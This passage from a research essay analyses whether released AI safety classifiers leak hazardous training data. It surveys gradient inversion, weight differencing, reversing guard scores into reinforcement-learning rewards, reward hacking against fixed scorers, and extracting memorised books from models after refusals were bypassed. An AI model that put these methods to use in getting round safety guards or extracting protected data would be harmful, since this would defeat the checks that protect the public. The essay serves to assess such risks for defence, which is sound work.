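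An attacker therefore needs a prior to choose between the solutions. Haim and colleagues used one when they restricted their search to valid pixel values. Refael and colleagues removed this restriction and added a constant to every pixel of the training images. The reconstructions bore only a vague likeness to the training images when the constant was small, and failed completely when it was large. Refael and colleagues' theory also implies that longer training leaves more room for false solutions. Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions, but their prior ruled out many of the false solutions.

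This proof is only mildly reassuring for text guards. Anyone who downloads a guard also gets its vocabulary, which is a strong prior for rejecting false solutions because a shifted point would almost never match a sequence of real tokens. The size of the search probably protects a guard better than the existence of false solutions does.

### Comparing a guard with its backbone

If the backbone is public, an outsider can subtract its weights from the guard's to see exactly how fine-tuning changed them. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this difference to choose public text as a substitute for the training data. They computed how training on each candidate document would change the backbone's weights, then selected documents whose combined effect pointed in the direction of the actual change.

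One test of this method used a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. A new model trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen this way reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. For film reviews, the figures were 64%, 55% and 81%. The original classifier labelled the passages.

But the chosen passages weren't much closer to the original texts than random ones, with 85.0% vocabulary overlap with the real news data compared with 82.3% for random passages. The method finds public text that can train a classifier to make a similar distinction, but it can't recover a document that isn't in the public collection. The rival bakery might get a good set of published cake recipes for training its own guard, but it still wouldn't have the honey cake recipe.

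*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of a classifier's fine-tuning data came from each category by comparing the classifier's weights with those of its backbone. The method mixes the two sets of weights in various proportions to imitate the stages of training, then measures how strongly samples from each category would push the weights towards the finished classifier. For BERT classifiers, the estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for assuming equal shares. For GPT-2, the error was about 10 points. To use this method, an outsider needs their own samples from every category.

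Applying this to a guard might show that its developers had collected far more examples on one kind of weapon than on another. That finding would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, but it wouldn't reveal the examples.

### Text in shared gradients

An outsider who can watch a guard's training may recover far more than one who has only the finished weights. This could matter if several laboratories wanted to train a guard together without showing one another their hazardous documents. They could use federated learning, in which each participant computes a gradient from its own documents and sends only that gradient to a coordinator, who combines them. Each gradient describes how to change the weights, unlike the input gradients used in inversion, and comes from a small batch of texts.

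Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, showed that the coordinator can often read the texts from the gradients. Let $Z$ be the table of token embeddings for a batch, each a list of $d$ numbers, $W$ one of the weight matrices in the first attention layer, and $Q = ZW$ its output. The gradient of the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}.$$

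Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. If the batch has fewer than $d$ tokens, the columns span only part of the $d$-dimensional space. That part contains the embedding of every token in the batch, but almost certainly not the embedding of any other token. Similarly, two arrows in a room define a flat plane, and a third pointing in a random direction will almost certainly stick out of it.

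The coordinator can test every token in the vocabulary and keep those that fit. In a GPT-type model, the input to the second layer at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the coordinator can rebuild a sentence from the beginning by trying each token it kept as the next one and applying the same test to the second layer. The attack is possible because text consists of separate tokens, which limits the number of candidates to test, although this property otherwise makes inversion hard.

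Most of the experiments used models learning to separate positive from negative sentences, a yes-or-no task like a guard's. With GPT-2, where $d$ is 768, the method recovered batches of 32 sentences almost exactly, but it broke down as the number of tokens approached or passed 768. With Llama 2, where $d$ is 4,096, it recovered batches of 128 sentences almost exactly and could in principle handle eight documents of 500 tokens each.

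BERT was harder to attack because its second layer combines information from the whole sentence, so the coordinator can't test one word at a time. The method recovered single sentences perfectly, but it recovered 37% to 74% of the words in batches of eight, depending on the dataset. A joint guard with a large generative backbone could therefore expose more of its participants' documents than one with a small encoder.

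An attacker can recover some of other participants' training text even from an average of everyone's updates. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a participant who sees only this average. The attacker subtracts their own contribution, recovers a few sentences, subtracts the effect of those sentences, and repeats this on what is left. In one test, this raised the number of sentences recovered exactly from 51 to 100 out of 128. The method recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from batches with more tokens than $d$, where earlier methods recovered none.

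These models were being trained to predict the next word, and the attack uses the information that this task provides about each word. It wouldn't carry over directly to a guard trained only on verdicts, but it might apply to one also trained on next-token prediction, as Anthropic's 2025 output guard was. Adding random noise to the shared gradients prevented exact recovery at every noise level Shrikanth and colleagues tested.

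Other recent work suggests the attacks are still improving. *SOMP* (2026) reports its largest gains on long texts and large batches, where many earlier methods failed. *TIGER* (2026) warns that the failures of existing attacks may make people underestimate the risk. None of these methods works from a finished guard's weights alone, because those weights combine thousands of updates that an outsider never saw.

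### Guards that can still write

Many open guards are generative language models with further training. Llama Guard builds on Meta's Llama models, WildGuard on Mistral 7B, ShieldGemma on Google's Gemma 2 and Qwen3Guard on Alibaba's Qwen3. Llama Guard 3 gives its verdict by writing the word "safe" or "unsafe", followed by a code for the type of harm. Such a model can be used as a generator without reattaching a word-prediction head, because it already uses that head to answer.

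Released guard classifiers cover weapons in varying detail. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 lists a category for indiscriminate weapons, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. ShieldGemma has a broad category for dangerous content that mentions firearms and explosives, and Qwen3Guard's violence category includes instructions for making weapons. Their developers trained them largely on prompts and model-written answers with safety labels, not on collections of technical papers, so some language model could already write much of that text. WildGuard's training data is already available, so there is little reason to recover it from the weights.

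Much of the backbone's knowledge probably survives this further training, as it did in the BERT experiments, because the classification loss doesn't penalise a guard for retaining information it doesn't need for classification. Restoring a guard's ability to write should therefore take much less training than teaching a new model the subject, although nobody appears to have measured this for weapons knowledge.

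An outsider who wants a generator can usually download the model the guard was built from. Llama 3.1, from which Meta made Llama Guard 3, already writes fluently, so there is no need to restore that ability in the guard. In such cases, the guard's weights add only what fine-tuning put into them. The risk is much greater if a developer releases a guard made from a private model, because the guard may then be the only public copy of a capable generator.

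How much can be recovered depends on the backbone. A small encoder like the *Deep Ignorance* filter was trained to fill gaps in existing text. Reattaching its word predictor would let it suggest single words, as in Mix and Match. Making it write a long procedure would take considerable training on other text. If that text covered the hazardous subject, much of the resulting knowledge would come from the new text rather than the guard.

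A large generative backbone can already write at length and can store far more knowledge. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the rate measured for generators, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, compared with 178 megabytes for the filter. If the backbone's pretraining data included hazardous documents, a guard built on it probably still contains much of what the backbone learned from them. An attacker who restored the guard's ability to write would then have access to that knowledge without having to recover any particular training text.

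A backbone pretrained on filtered data can write just as well as an unfiltered one but has much less hazardous knowledge to express. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is a guard made from gpt-oss, an open model whose pretraining data OpenAI filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Such a guard could still contain whatever the filter missed and anything it learned from hazardous examples during guard training.

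How much a filtered backbone relearns from those examples is unknown. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up on medical text after 0.10 million tokens, and the *Deep Ignorance* filter's 67,517 positive documents would total about 34 million tokens at 500 tokens each. Wallat and colleagues found that training on labels teaches facts less effectively than training on the words themselves, so a guard trained only to classify might relearn fairly little. But if its developers added next-token prediction on the hazardous examples, they would be teaching the backbone the text they had filtered out.

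## Using the score to train a generator that lacks the knowledge

An outsider who can't get text out of a guard might still use its scores to train a filtered generator. The generator would write many texts, the guard would score each one, and the outsider would train the generator to write more texts like the high-scoring ones.

### The training loop

This is reinforcement learning, a standard way of training language models. In a common version, the generator writes a group of attempts at the same prompt, say 16, and a scorer gives each a numerical reward. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The updated generator writes the next group, and the process repeats thousands of times. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, points out that a model trained this way can find strategies that appear in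 no example, but that what it can learn is limited by how well the reward identifies good attempts.

For a single prompt, the objective that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the generator writes text $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is that probability before training, and $r(y)$ is the reward. The KL term measures how far the generator has drifted. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the texts the generator now writes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the generator can lose its fluency or exploit flaws in the reward.

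The best possible generator for this objective has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two texts get the same reward, training leaves their relative probability exactly where it started.

Suppose the rival bakery trains a generator against the honey cake guard with $\lambda = 0.1$. A message about the secret recipe scores 1 and a message about anything else scores 0, so training multiplies the odds of writing about the recipe by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If one message in 100 was about the recipe before training, more than 99 in 100 would be afterwards. But if messages giving two different oven temperatures score 0.996 and 0.993, training changes the odds between them by a factor of only $e^{0.03}$, or about 1.03. The trained generator almost always writes about the recipe, but its baking instructions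 are hardly more accurate than before.

### Guards as reward models

Developers already use scores like a guard's as rewards, but with the opposite sign. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One scorer rates how helpful an answer is, $h$, and another rates how well it complies with the safety policy, $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

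$$r = h \cdot s,$$

so a serious violation earns nothing however helpful it is. Open guards can do this work too. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, trained models to reason more safely with a reward that drew on the judgements of gpt-oss-safeguard.

Replacing $s$ with $1 - s$ would reverse the direction of training with one line of code, but the reversed training would be harder. Any language model can write a refusal, so safety training has plenty of good attempts to reinforce from the start. In the reversed version, a filtered generator would have to produce text it never learned.

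The scorer that Yuan and colleagues describe is also more informative than one that reacts only to the topic. Its score depends on how far an answer would lower the barrier to a harmful act, and it rates step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting as worse than a general overview. Reversing the score would therefore reward detail, but not necessarily correct detail, since the scorer judges the answer by reading it.

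### Waiting for the first success

If the generator writes the right answer with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average to earn its first reward, and about $3/p$ to have a 95% chance of earning one. Suppose a recipe has ten settings and the guard rewards only the complete recipe. A generator that gets each setting right half the time succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it has a 10% chance on each setting, it succeeds once in ten billion.

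A generator can't learn reliably from one success. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues measured how many successes a generator needs. They trained small language models from scratch on millions of simple puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. They controlled how often the training games showed a player switching tools after two failures, then rewarded the models for winning.

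Nine of ten runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in one in 23 such decisions in the games, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in at most one in 232. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer, because the key still won most games and so kept being rewarded.

Success was best predicted by how many groups would contain at least one winning switch. A run had an even chance of learning the switch with about 35 such groups and a 90% chance with about 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had previously seemed out of reach, so a generator can learn a rare answer, but it needs much more training to do so.

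When $p$ is small, 35 successful groups take roughly $35/p$ attempts. The generator with a 10% chance on each setting would have to write about 350 billion recipes. The 35 comes from a toy world and will differ for other models and tasks, but the number of attempts should still grow in proportion to $1/p$.

The drift penalty makes this worse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula above implies that training can multiply the probability of any text by at most $e^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a recipe with an initial probability of one in ten billion can reach at most about one in 450,000. To raise it further, an attacker would have to weaken the penalty, which also reduces the protection against exploiting the scorer's flaws.

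In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on the starting probability in ordinary language models. They rewarded models only for writing one exact movie quote. The table shows how often each model wrote it.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
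| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing, because it never wrote the quote and so never earned a reward.

Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit by rewarding Qwen3-1.7B according to how closely its text resembled the quote. The model ended up writing the exact quote almost half the time. On a competition mathematics problem, an all-or-nothing reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%, while partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. A guard whose score rose with each correct setting would help a generator in the same way.

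But computing such a reward requires already having the answer. Measuring the distance to a quote takes the quote itself, and the mathematics grader gave credit for steps in a known solution. Clay and colleagues conclude that partial credit can teach behaviour that a model almost never shows, but their successes started from rates of 0.5% and 3.9%. When they first trained the model until it never gave the right answer, partial credit raised its average reward to about 0.6 but never led the model to give that answer. A filtered generator might likewise learn some of the steps without ever producing the full answer.

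### Bringing out what the filter missed

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that filtering is incomplete, so a filtered generator may still contain facts that it rarely states. Reinforcement learning is good at getting models to state such facts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), Yang, Zang and colleagues rewarded three language models for correct answers to factual questions, then tested them on questions about other facts. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30% to 46% on the Natural Questions dataset.

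After training, the models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the test questions they had previously got wrong in all 128 attempts. But the untrained models could usually answer the same questions when Yang and colleagues allowed 256 attempts at each, so training had mostly made rare correct answers common. On SimpleQA, a harder set where the models started at about 4% to 5%, training produced no real improvement. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar result in its own experiments, where training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three.

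This could make a filtered generator more dangerous than its first answers suggest. However, the method would recover only knowledge the generator already had, and it needs a reward for correct answers. Yang and colleagues had a large language model check each answer against the known correct one. A guard that scores the topic would reward a wrong answer about the honey cake as much as a right one.

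### A score that stops changing

Like the input gradient, a guard's score becomes much less useful once the guard classifies the topic with high confidence. Every attempt then scores close to 1, and if all the attempts in a group get the same score, none is above average and the generator learns nothing from the group.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. They define the reward variance as

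$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two texts that the generator writes independently. The time that training needs to improve the generator by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. For example, if half the attempts score 0 and half score 1, the variance is 0.25. If all of them score around 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.002, the variance is 0.000004, and the minimum training time is about 40 times longer.

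A generator learns very slowly from a scorer whose scores differ only by tiny amounts, even if the scorer ranks every pair of texts correctly. A much less accurate scorer with larger differences between its scores can work better. So even if the bakery's guard gave the correct oven temperature a very slightly higher score, the generator might take a long time to learn it.

An attacker could magnify the differences between scores. Some training methods do this by dividing each group's scores by their spread, so that a gap of 0.003 counts for as much as a gap of 1 did earlier. The attacker could also use the raw number behind the score, as some inversion methods do. But both approaches magnify every remaining difference, including those from wording and length. If these are larger than the differences from correctness, the generator will mostly learn to phrase a recipe in the way the guard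 rates as most harmful.

### Learning the guard's mistakes

Training against a fixed scorer tends to find its errors. In a 2022 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, one reward model stood in for human judgement while a language model trained against an imperfect substitute for it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the language model's drift from its starting point, then declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that the problem persists in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and even in picking the highest-scoring of many outputs.

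The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks texts correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring text does no harm. Whether errors do harm depends on which texts they favour. In another case from the paper, changing the prompt raised the measured match between a model's explanations and the desired ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the right vocabulary but was no better at its task, finding defects.

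A guard probably also errs towards flagging text that merely uses forbidden-sounding vocabulary, because developers want it to catch forbidden content in unusual forms and can tolerate some false alarms. A generator trained on the guard's score can produce such text much more easily than a correct procedure. The bakery's generator might end up writing confident-sounding recipes full of invented quantities.

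### Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) seem to show that a generator can learn everything from a classifier. A GAN's generator may start by producing noise and end by producing realistic faces, without ever seeing a photograph. It learns only from a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish real photographs from generated ones. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) recounts how researchers later used such discriminators as rewards to train models to imitate examples of good behaviour.

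A GAN's discriminator keeps training on real data. If the generator produces a texture that the discriminator wrongly accepts, the discriminator soon sees many fakes with that texture and real photographs without it, and learns to reject the fakes. This corrects the error and gives the generator new information about real photographs. A guard that an outsider has downloaded doesn't change, so the generator can keep exploiting any error it finds.

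In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft trained smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers. The reward came from a discriminator that learned to distinguish the student model's answers from GPT-5-Chat's. When they kept the discriminator fixed, the student began exploiting it after about 300 training steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like GPT-5-Chat's. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when they retrained the discriminator throughout.

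The students had first trained directly on the teacher's answers. When the researchers skipped this step for one student, its score on an automatic test of answer quality still rose from 48.7 to 49.7, compared with 50.8 for the full method. A student can therefore learn something useful from a discriminator without seeing any of the teacher's answers. The students probably learned mostly style from it. Those trained with the discriminator scored higher than those that only copied the teacher's answers, but used fewer of the teacher's exact phrases.

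An outsider would need real hazardous documents to retrain a guard this way, and could instead train the generator on them directly.

### Code examples behind a reward model

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), by Pappu, Porter and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google, is the most direct test of whether a scorer's training examples reach a generator. They studied models that suggest the next piece of a program, and had another model write 6,554 short Python programs to stand in for sensitive data. In 1,489 of these programs, they replaced a file path with one of 100 invented paths that looked like private information, such as a folder with someone's name on it. They labelled the completions with invented paths as good. They labelled the completions from another 1,503 programs, which kept their original paths, as bad. They then took a random line from each remaining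 program as its completion and labelled it as good.

They then taught this material to two copies of a generator with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained the first copy directly on the programs. For the second, they trained a reward model on the labelled completions and other code, then trained the generator to raise the reward model's score. This second copy saw how the programs began but never saw the completions. The reward model had clearly learned its examples, because it scored the good completions high and the bad ones low.

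To test for memorisation, Pappu and colleagues gave each generator the beginning of a program. They counted a completion as memorised if it differed from the original by no more than about 10% and if a model that had never seen the data didn't produce the same thing.

| Material | Direct training | Only through the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code memorised | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Planted file paths reproduced | 50% | 0% |

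The results were similar with larger models and other datasets, including ordinary conversations. The researchers also trained generators directly on the good and bad labels, without a reward model in between. Two generators trained this way memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the lines of code, though only 0.6% of the file paths. Using a reward model therefore made a very large difference to how much of the code was memorised, when measured by lines.

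The drift penalty could have caused this failure, because it limits how far the generator can change to raise its score. But when Pappu and colleagues made the penalty very weak, the generator collapsed and answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. They suspect this happened because comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the programs, and the reward model had learned to associate them with a good label. They then tried a reward model trained only on the file paths, again with a weak penalty, and still found no memorised paths.

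In a sense, the "#" leaked a fact about the reward model's training data, which is that many of the good completions were comments. But that fact was very general, and the "#" displaced anything more specific. A generator trained hard against a guard might similarly reveal which words are most typical of hazardous text.

These results are reassuring about ordinary training, but nobody in the study was trying to extract anything. An attacker could choose the prompts and rewards for that purpose, run many more rounds, and discard the runs that collapsed. The test also counted only near copies, so it would have missed a generator that had learned the content in other words. On the other hand, the researchers gave the generator the real beginnings of the programs, which an attacker usually would not have. They also cite earlier work in which an attacker had to corrupt a relatively large share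 of a reward model's training data to affect the generator.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried much harder to make a model dangerous before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, whose pretraining data it had filtered. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in computer security. For biology, they trained it on expert questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, rewarded it for not refusing, and taught it to use a web browser better.

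The model's biology scores rose substantially, but it still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. The researchers concluded that it might add a small amount of risk beyond that of other open models.

Reinforcement learning against a score could have contributed to this improvement in more than one way. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the anti-refusal training and the browser. The anti-refusal training did use a reward, but it got the model to give answers using knowledge it already had. On one test, the released model had scored zero only because it refused to answer. The browser supplied facts from the web, where a person could also have found them. Only the rest of the improvement could come from biology that the model learned by being scored.

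The computer-security half of the study suggests how small that remainder might be. The original model never refused those tasks. After training, it made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Nearly all of any improvement therefore had to come from the reward, which was reliable because each training exercise had a definite solution. The model's scores on the hardest exercises rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. The comparison is imperfect because the model had already had a great deal of similar training and the new set contained only 264 exercises.

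The study also differs from the bakery's situation in ways that make extraction look easier than it would be. It did not use a guard's scores as rewards, and many of its biology questions had known answers. And gpt-oss already knew some biology. It did about as well as its general ability would predict when compared with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not cut back the biology data in the same way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that training on the documents they had filtered out might add more than further reinforcement learning, since many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge of the world.

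A model's test scores can rise even when its rewards contain no useful information. Clay and colleagues gave models random rewards, and one already strong in mathematics improved when it practised on a narrow set of mathematics problems. Random rewards reinforce whatever a model writes most often, which for this model was often correct. Another model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32% after similar training. To show that a generator had learned something from a guard, researchers would have to train the same generator with random scores and compare the results.

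### The reversed toxicity predictor

The best evidence that a score can lead a generator to dangerous knowledge is the drug-discovery experiment in which Urbina and colleagues reversed a penalty for toxicity. The generator proposed known chemical weapons that were not in its training data, and many of its new molecules had higher predicted toxicity than those weapons.

The search worked because it faced few of the obstacles that stop a filtered generator from learning from a guard. The generator had learned chemistry from a public database of mostly drug-like molecules, so it didn't need billions of attempts to produce a plausible molecule. A molecule's structure is also shorter to describe than a procedure, and the software could build a good structure gradually from parts it already handled well.

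The score was also much more informative than a guard's, because the toxicity predictor was trained on measurements of how living things respond to different doses rather than on topic labels. Two molecules in the same dangerous class could have very different scores, so the score continued to guide the search after the generator had found the right general area. In the bakery example, this would be a scorer trained on the ratings of people who had tasted thousands of cakes. It could lead a competent baker's generator towards a very good honey cake even if it had never been trained on the secret recipe.

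The experiment has the same weakness as other searches against a fixed score. The molecules with the most extreme predictions are also the ones the predictor is most likely to get wrong, and nobody tested them. The known weapons are better evidence, because their toxicity is well established and the predictor was right about them. But the team had directed the search towards that kind of compound, which makes the rediscoveries less surprising.

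The case shows that a scorer trained on measurements of harm can be hazardous even if its developers built it for safety and it can't generate text. It is much weaker evidence that a guard is hazardous when the guard's training labels record only whether a text is about something forbidden. A guard trained on measured outcomes, so that it blocks only what really works, would be much more like the toxicity predictor.

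### Exact checkers

Mathematics has an even better scorer, the proof checker, which is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. In 2026, proof checkers helped AI models find new mathematics, including proofs that no human had written.

A proof checker contains none of these proofs and only applies the rules of logic to what the model produces. A generator can therefore learn things from a scorer that the scorer has not stored. If a guard could reliably tell working procedures from failed ones, it could guide a search to a procedure that was in neither its own training data nor the generator's, so it would be a hazard even if it had memorised nothing.

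An exact checker also keeps a model from learning to exploit the scorer's mistakes, because making a false proof sound more mathematical won't get it accepted. The model still has to wait for its first success, since a checker that only accepts or rejects gives no credit for a near miss. Models get past this in mathematics because they are already good enough that some of their attempts succeed. A filtered generator would lack that ability in its forbidden subject.

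No text guard described so far comes close to this. Unlike the validity of a proof, which depends only on its text, the success of a laboratory procedure depends on the physical world. A guard can compare the text with what it learned in training, but it can't carry out the steps. The bakery's guard could give a message the highest possible score for containing a honey cake recipe, but it couldn't test whether the cake would rise.

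Computer code is an exception, because anyone can run a program to check whether it works. The security exercises in OpenAI's study had this kind of test. An attacker training a generator on such tasks already has a better scorer than a guard, so the guard adds little.

A large general-purpose model used to judge correctness would fall somewhere in between. A generator could learn from its judgements until it began producing wrong answers that the judge accepted. But most such models can also write, so an attacker who had one and could get past its refusals would do better to ask it for the procedure.

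## How the leakage compares with that of a generator

An unfiltered generator trained on the same hazardous documents is a useful baseline for judging how serious a guard's leaks are, because the simplest way to get hazardous text from a language model is to ask one that can write it. The comparison is different for developers who have a filtered generator, because their guard may contain more hazardous knowledge than the generator does.

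### What a generator gives back

Carlini and colleagues recovered training text from a generator in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), and in 2023 Nasr and colleagues got an early version of ChatGPT to repeat passages of its training text word for word. The usual test gives a model 50 tokens from a document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated how probable the exact continuation was:

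$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

They counted a passage as memorised if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a total next-token loss of about 10 bits over the 50 tokens. Ordinary text falls far below this threshold. In a novel published after the models were trained, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotes.

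Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole book collection, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, the model reproduced the entire book with a similarity to the original of 0.992 out of 1.

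Popular books seem to be the easiest to extract. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used models of the same family to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, and found that extraction worked better the more popular a book was. Popular books probably appear many times in the training data, while an obscure technical paper may appear only once, so a generator is much less likely to recite the paper.

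Commercial models recite books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested four models on 13 books in 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Given a plain request, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers bypassed the refusals, Claude produced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%. Most of the other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

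A single attempt can also understate what a model has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that the extraction rate for *The Great Gatsby* from Llama 2 70B is about 7% when the model always picks the most likely next token, but about 21% when the test counts every passage the model has a substantial probability of generating.

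A generator can leak knowledge by explaining it in its own words as well as by reciting its training data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large text collections without duplicates, the models completed passages from their training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen, and they succeeded because they were good at predicting text in general. A generator that had read a thousand honey cake recipes could similarly write a decent one without having memorised any of them. For hazardous subjects, this general competence probably matters more than recitation, and a guard outputs nothing comparable.

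### Room for the text

One reason generators recite so little of their training data is that they can't store much of it. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per training token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a generator would need about a trillion parameters just to memorise all the facts in Wikidata.

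A guard has far more capacity per training example than a generator. The *Deep Ignorance* filter has 395 million parameters and learned from about 198,000 documents. At 3.6 bits per parameter and 500 tokens per document, it has about 14 bits of capacity per training token, roughly 7,000 times as much as the generator. Pretraining has already used some of that capacity, and the 3.6 figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, but neither is likely to close such a large gap.

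So lack of space doesn't explain why researchers have recovered so little text from classifiers. The training task is a better explanation, since it rewards a guard only for getting the label right. Memorising its labels would take up little of a guard's capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that small transformers can memorise about 0.78 bits of random labels per parameter. This is lower than Morris and colleagues' figure for random text, although the two experiments used different models. At that rate, the filter could store about 39 megabytes of labels, while its training labels take up only about 25 kilobytes at one bit each.

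### The same test on both kinds of model

Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, compared the two kinds of model directly using membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. They trained text classifiers of similar sizes from scratch on nine public datasets, such as news articles and film reviews. The discriminative classifiers read a text and output a label, as most guards do. The generative ones learned to write texts for each label and classified a text by checking which label made it most probable.

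Makroo and colleagues measured leakage as the chance that a text from the training data looks more like training data than a text from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the strongest of their attacks on output probabilities, the average was 0.62 for discriminative classifiers and 0.81 for generative ones. The results varied a lot between datasets, but the difference fits their theory. A generative classifier's score for a text $x$ and a label $y$ has two parts:

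$$\log P(x, y) = \log P(x) + \log P(y \mid x).$$

The first part measures how familiar the text is to the model, and it rises if the model has memorised the text. A discriminative classifier never computes this part. The second part measures how well the label fits the text.

A further experiment is more relevant to guards. Makroo and colleagues trained models to predict each text and then its label. The attack scored 0.55, hardly better than guessing, when the model revealed only the label's probability, and 0.95 when it also revealed the joint score. The model had memorised just as much in both cases, but the label's probability alone exposed little of it.

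Anthropic's 2025 output guard also learned to predict the next token of its training texts. An interface that shows only verdicts would hide whatever the guard memorised that way. Someone with the weights could compute the hidden part of the score, provided the guard still had its next-token predictor. Makroo and colleagues didn't test attacks on weights, but their result suggests that releasing the weights of such a guard could reveal much more than years of public use.

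An older paper, *LOGAN* (2017), came to the opposite conclusion. It found membership inference harder on generative models, because a classifier outputs its confidence in a label and the generative models of the time provided no such signal. *LOGAN* attacked GANs, which produce samples without giving their probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

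Guards do leak membership. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters to recognise things like toxic requests and users in distress. For a text $x$ with label $y$, their main attack compares the guard's confidence with that of a similar classifier trained on other data:

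$$s(x, y) = \log f_{\text{guard}}(y \mid x) - \log f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

If the guard is confident about a text that is difficult for the other classifier, that text was probably in the guard's training data. The attack therefore works best on borderline examples. By concentrating on these, Hughes and colleagues identified 19% of the training conversations labelled as distress, at a false-positive rate of 5%. This was 3.5 times as many as the same kind of attack found without that focus.

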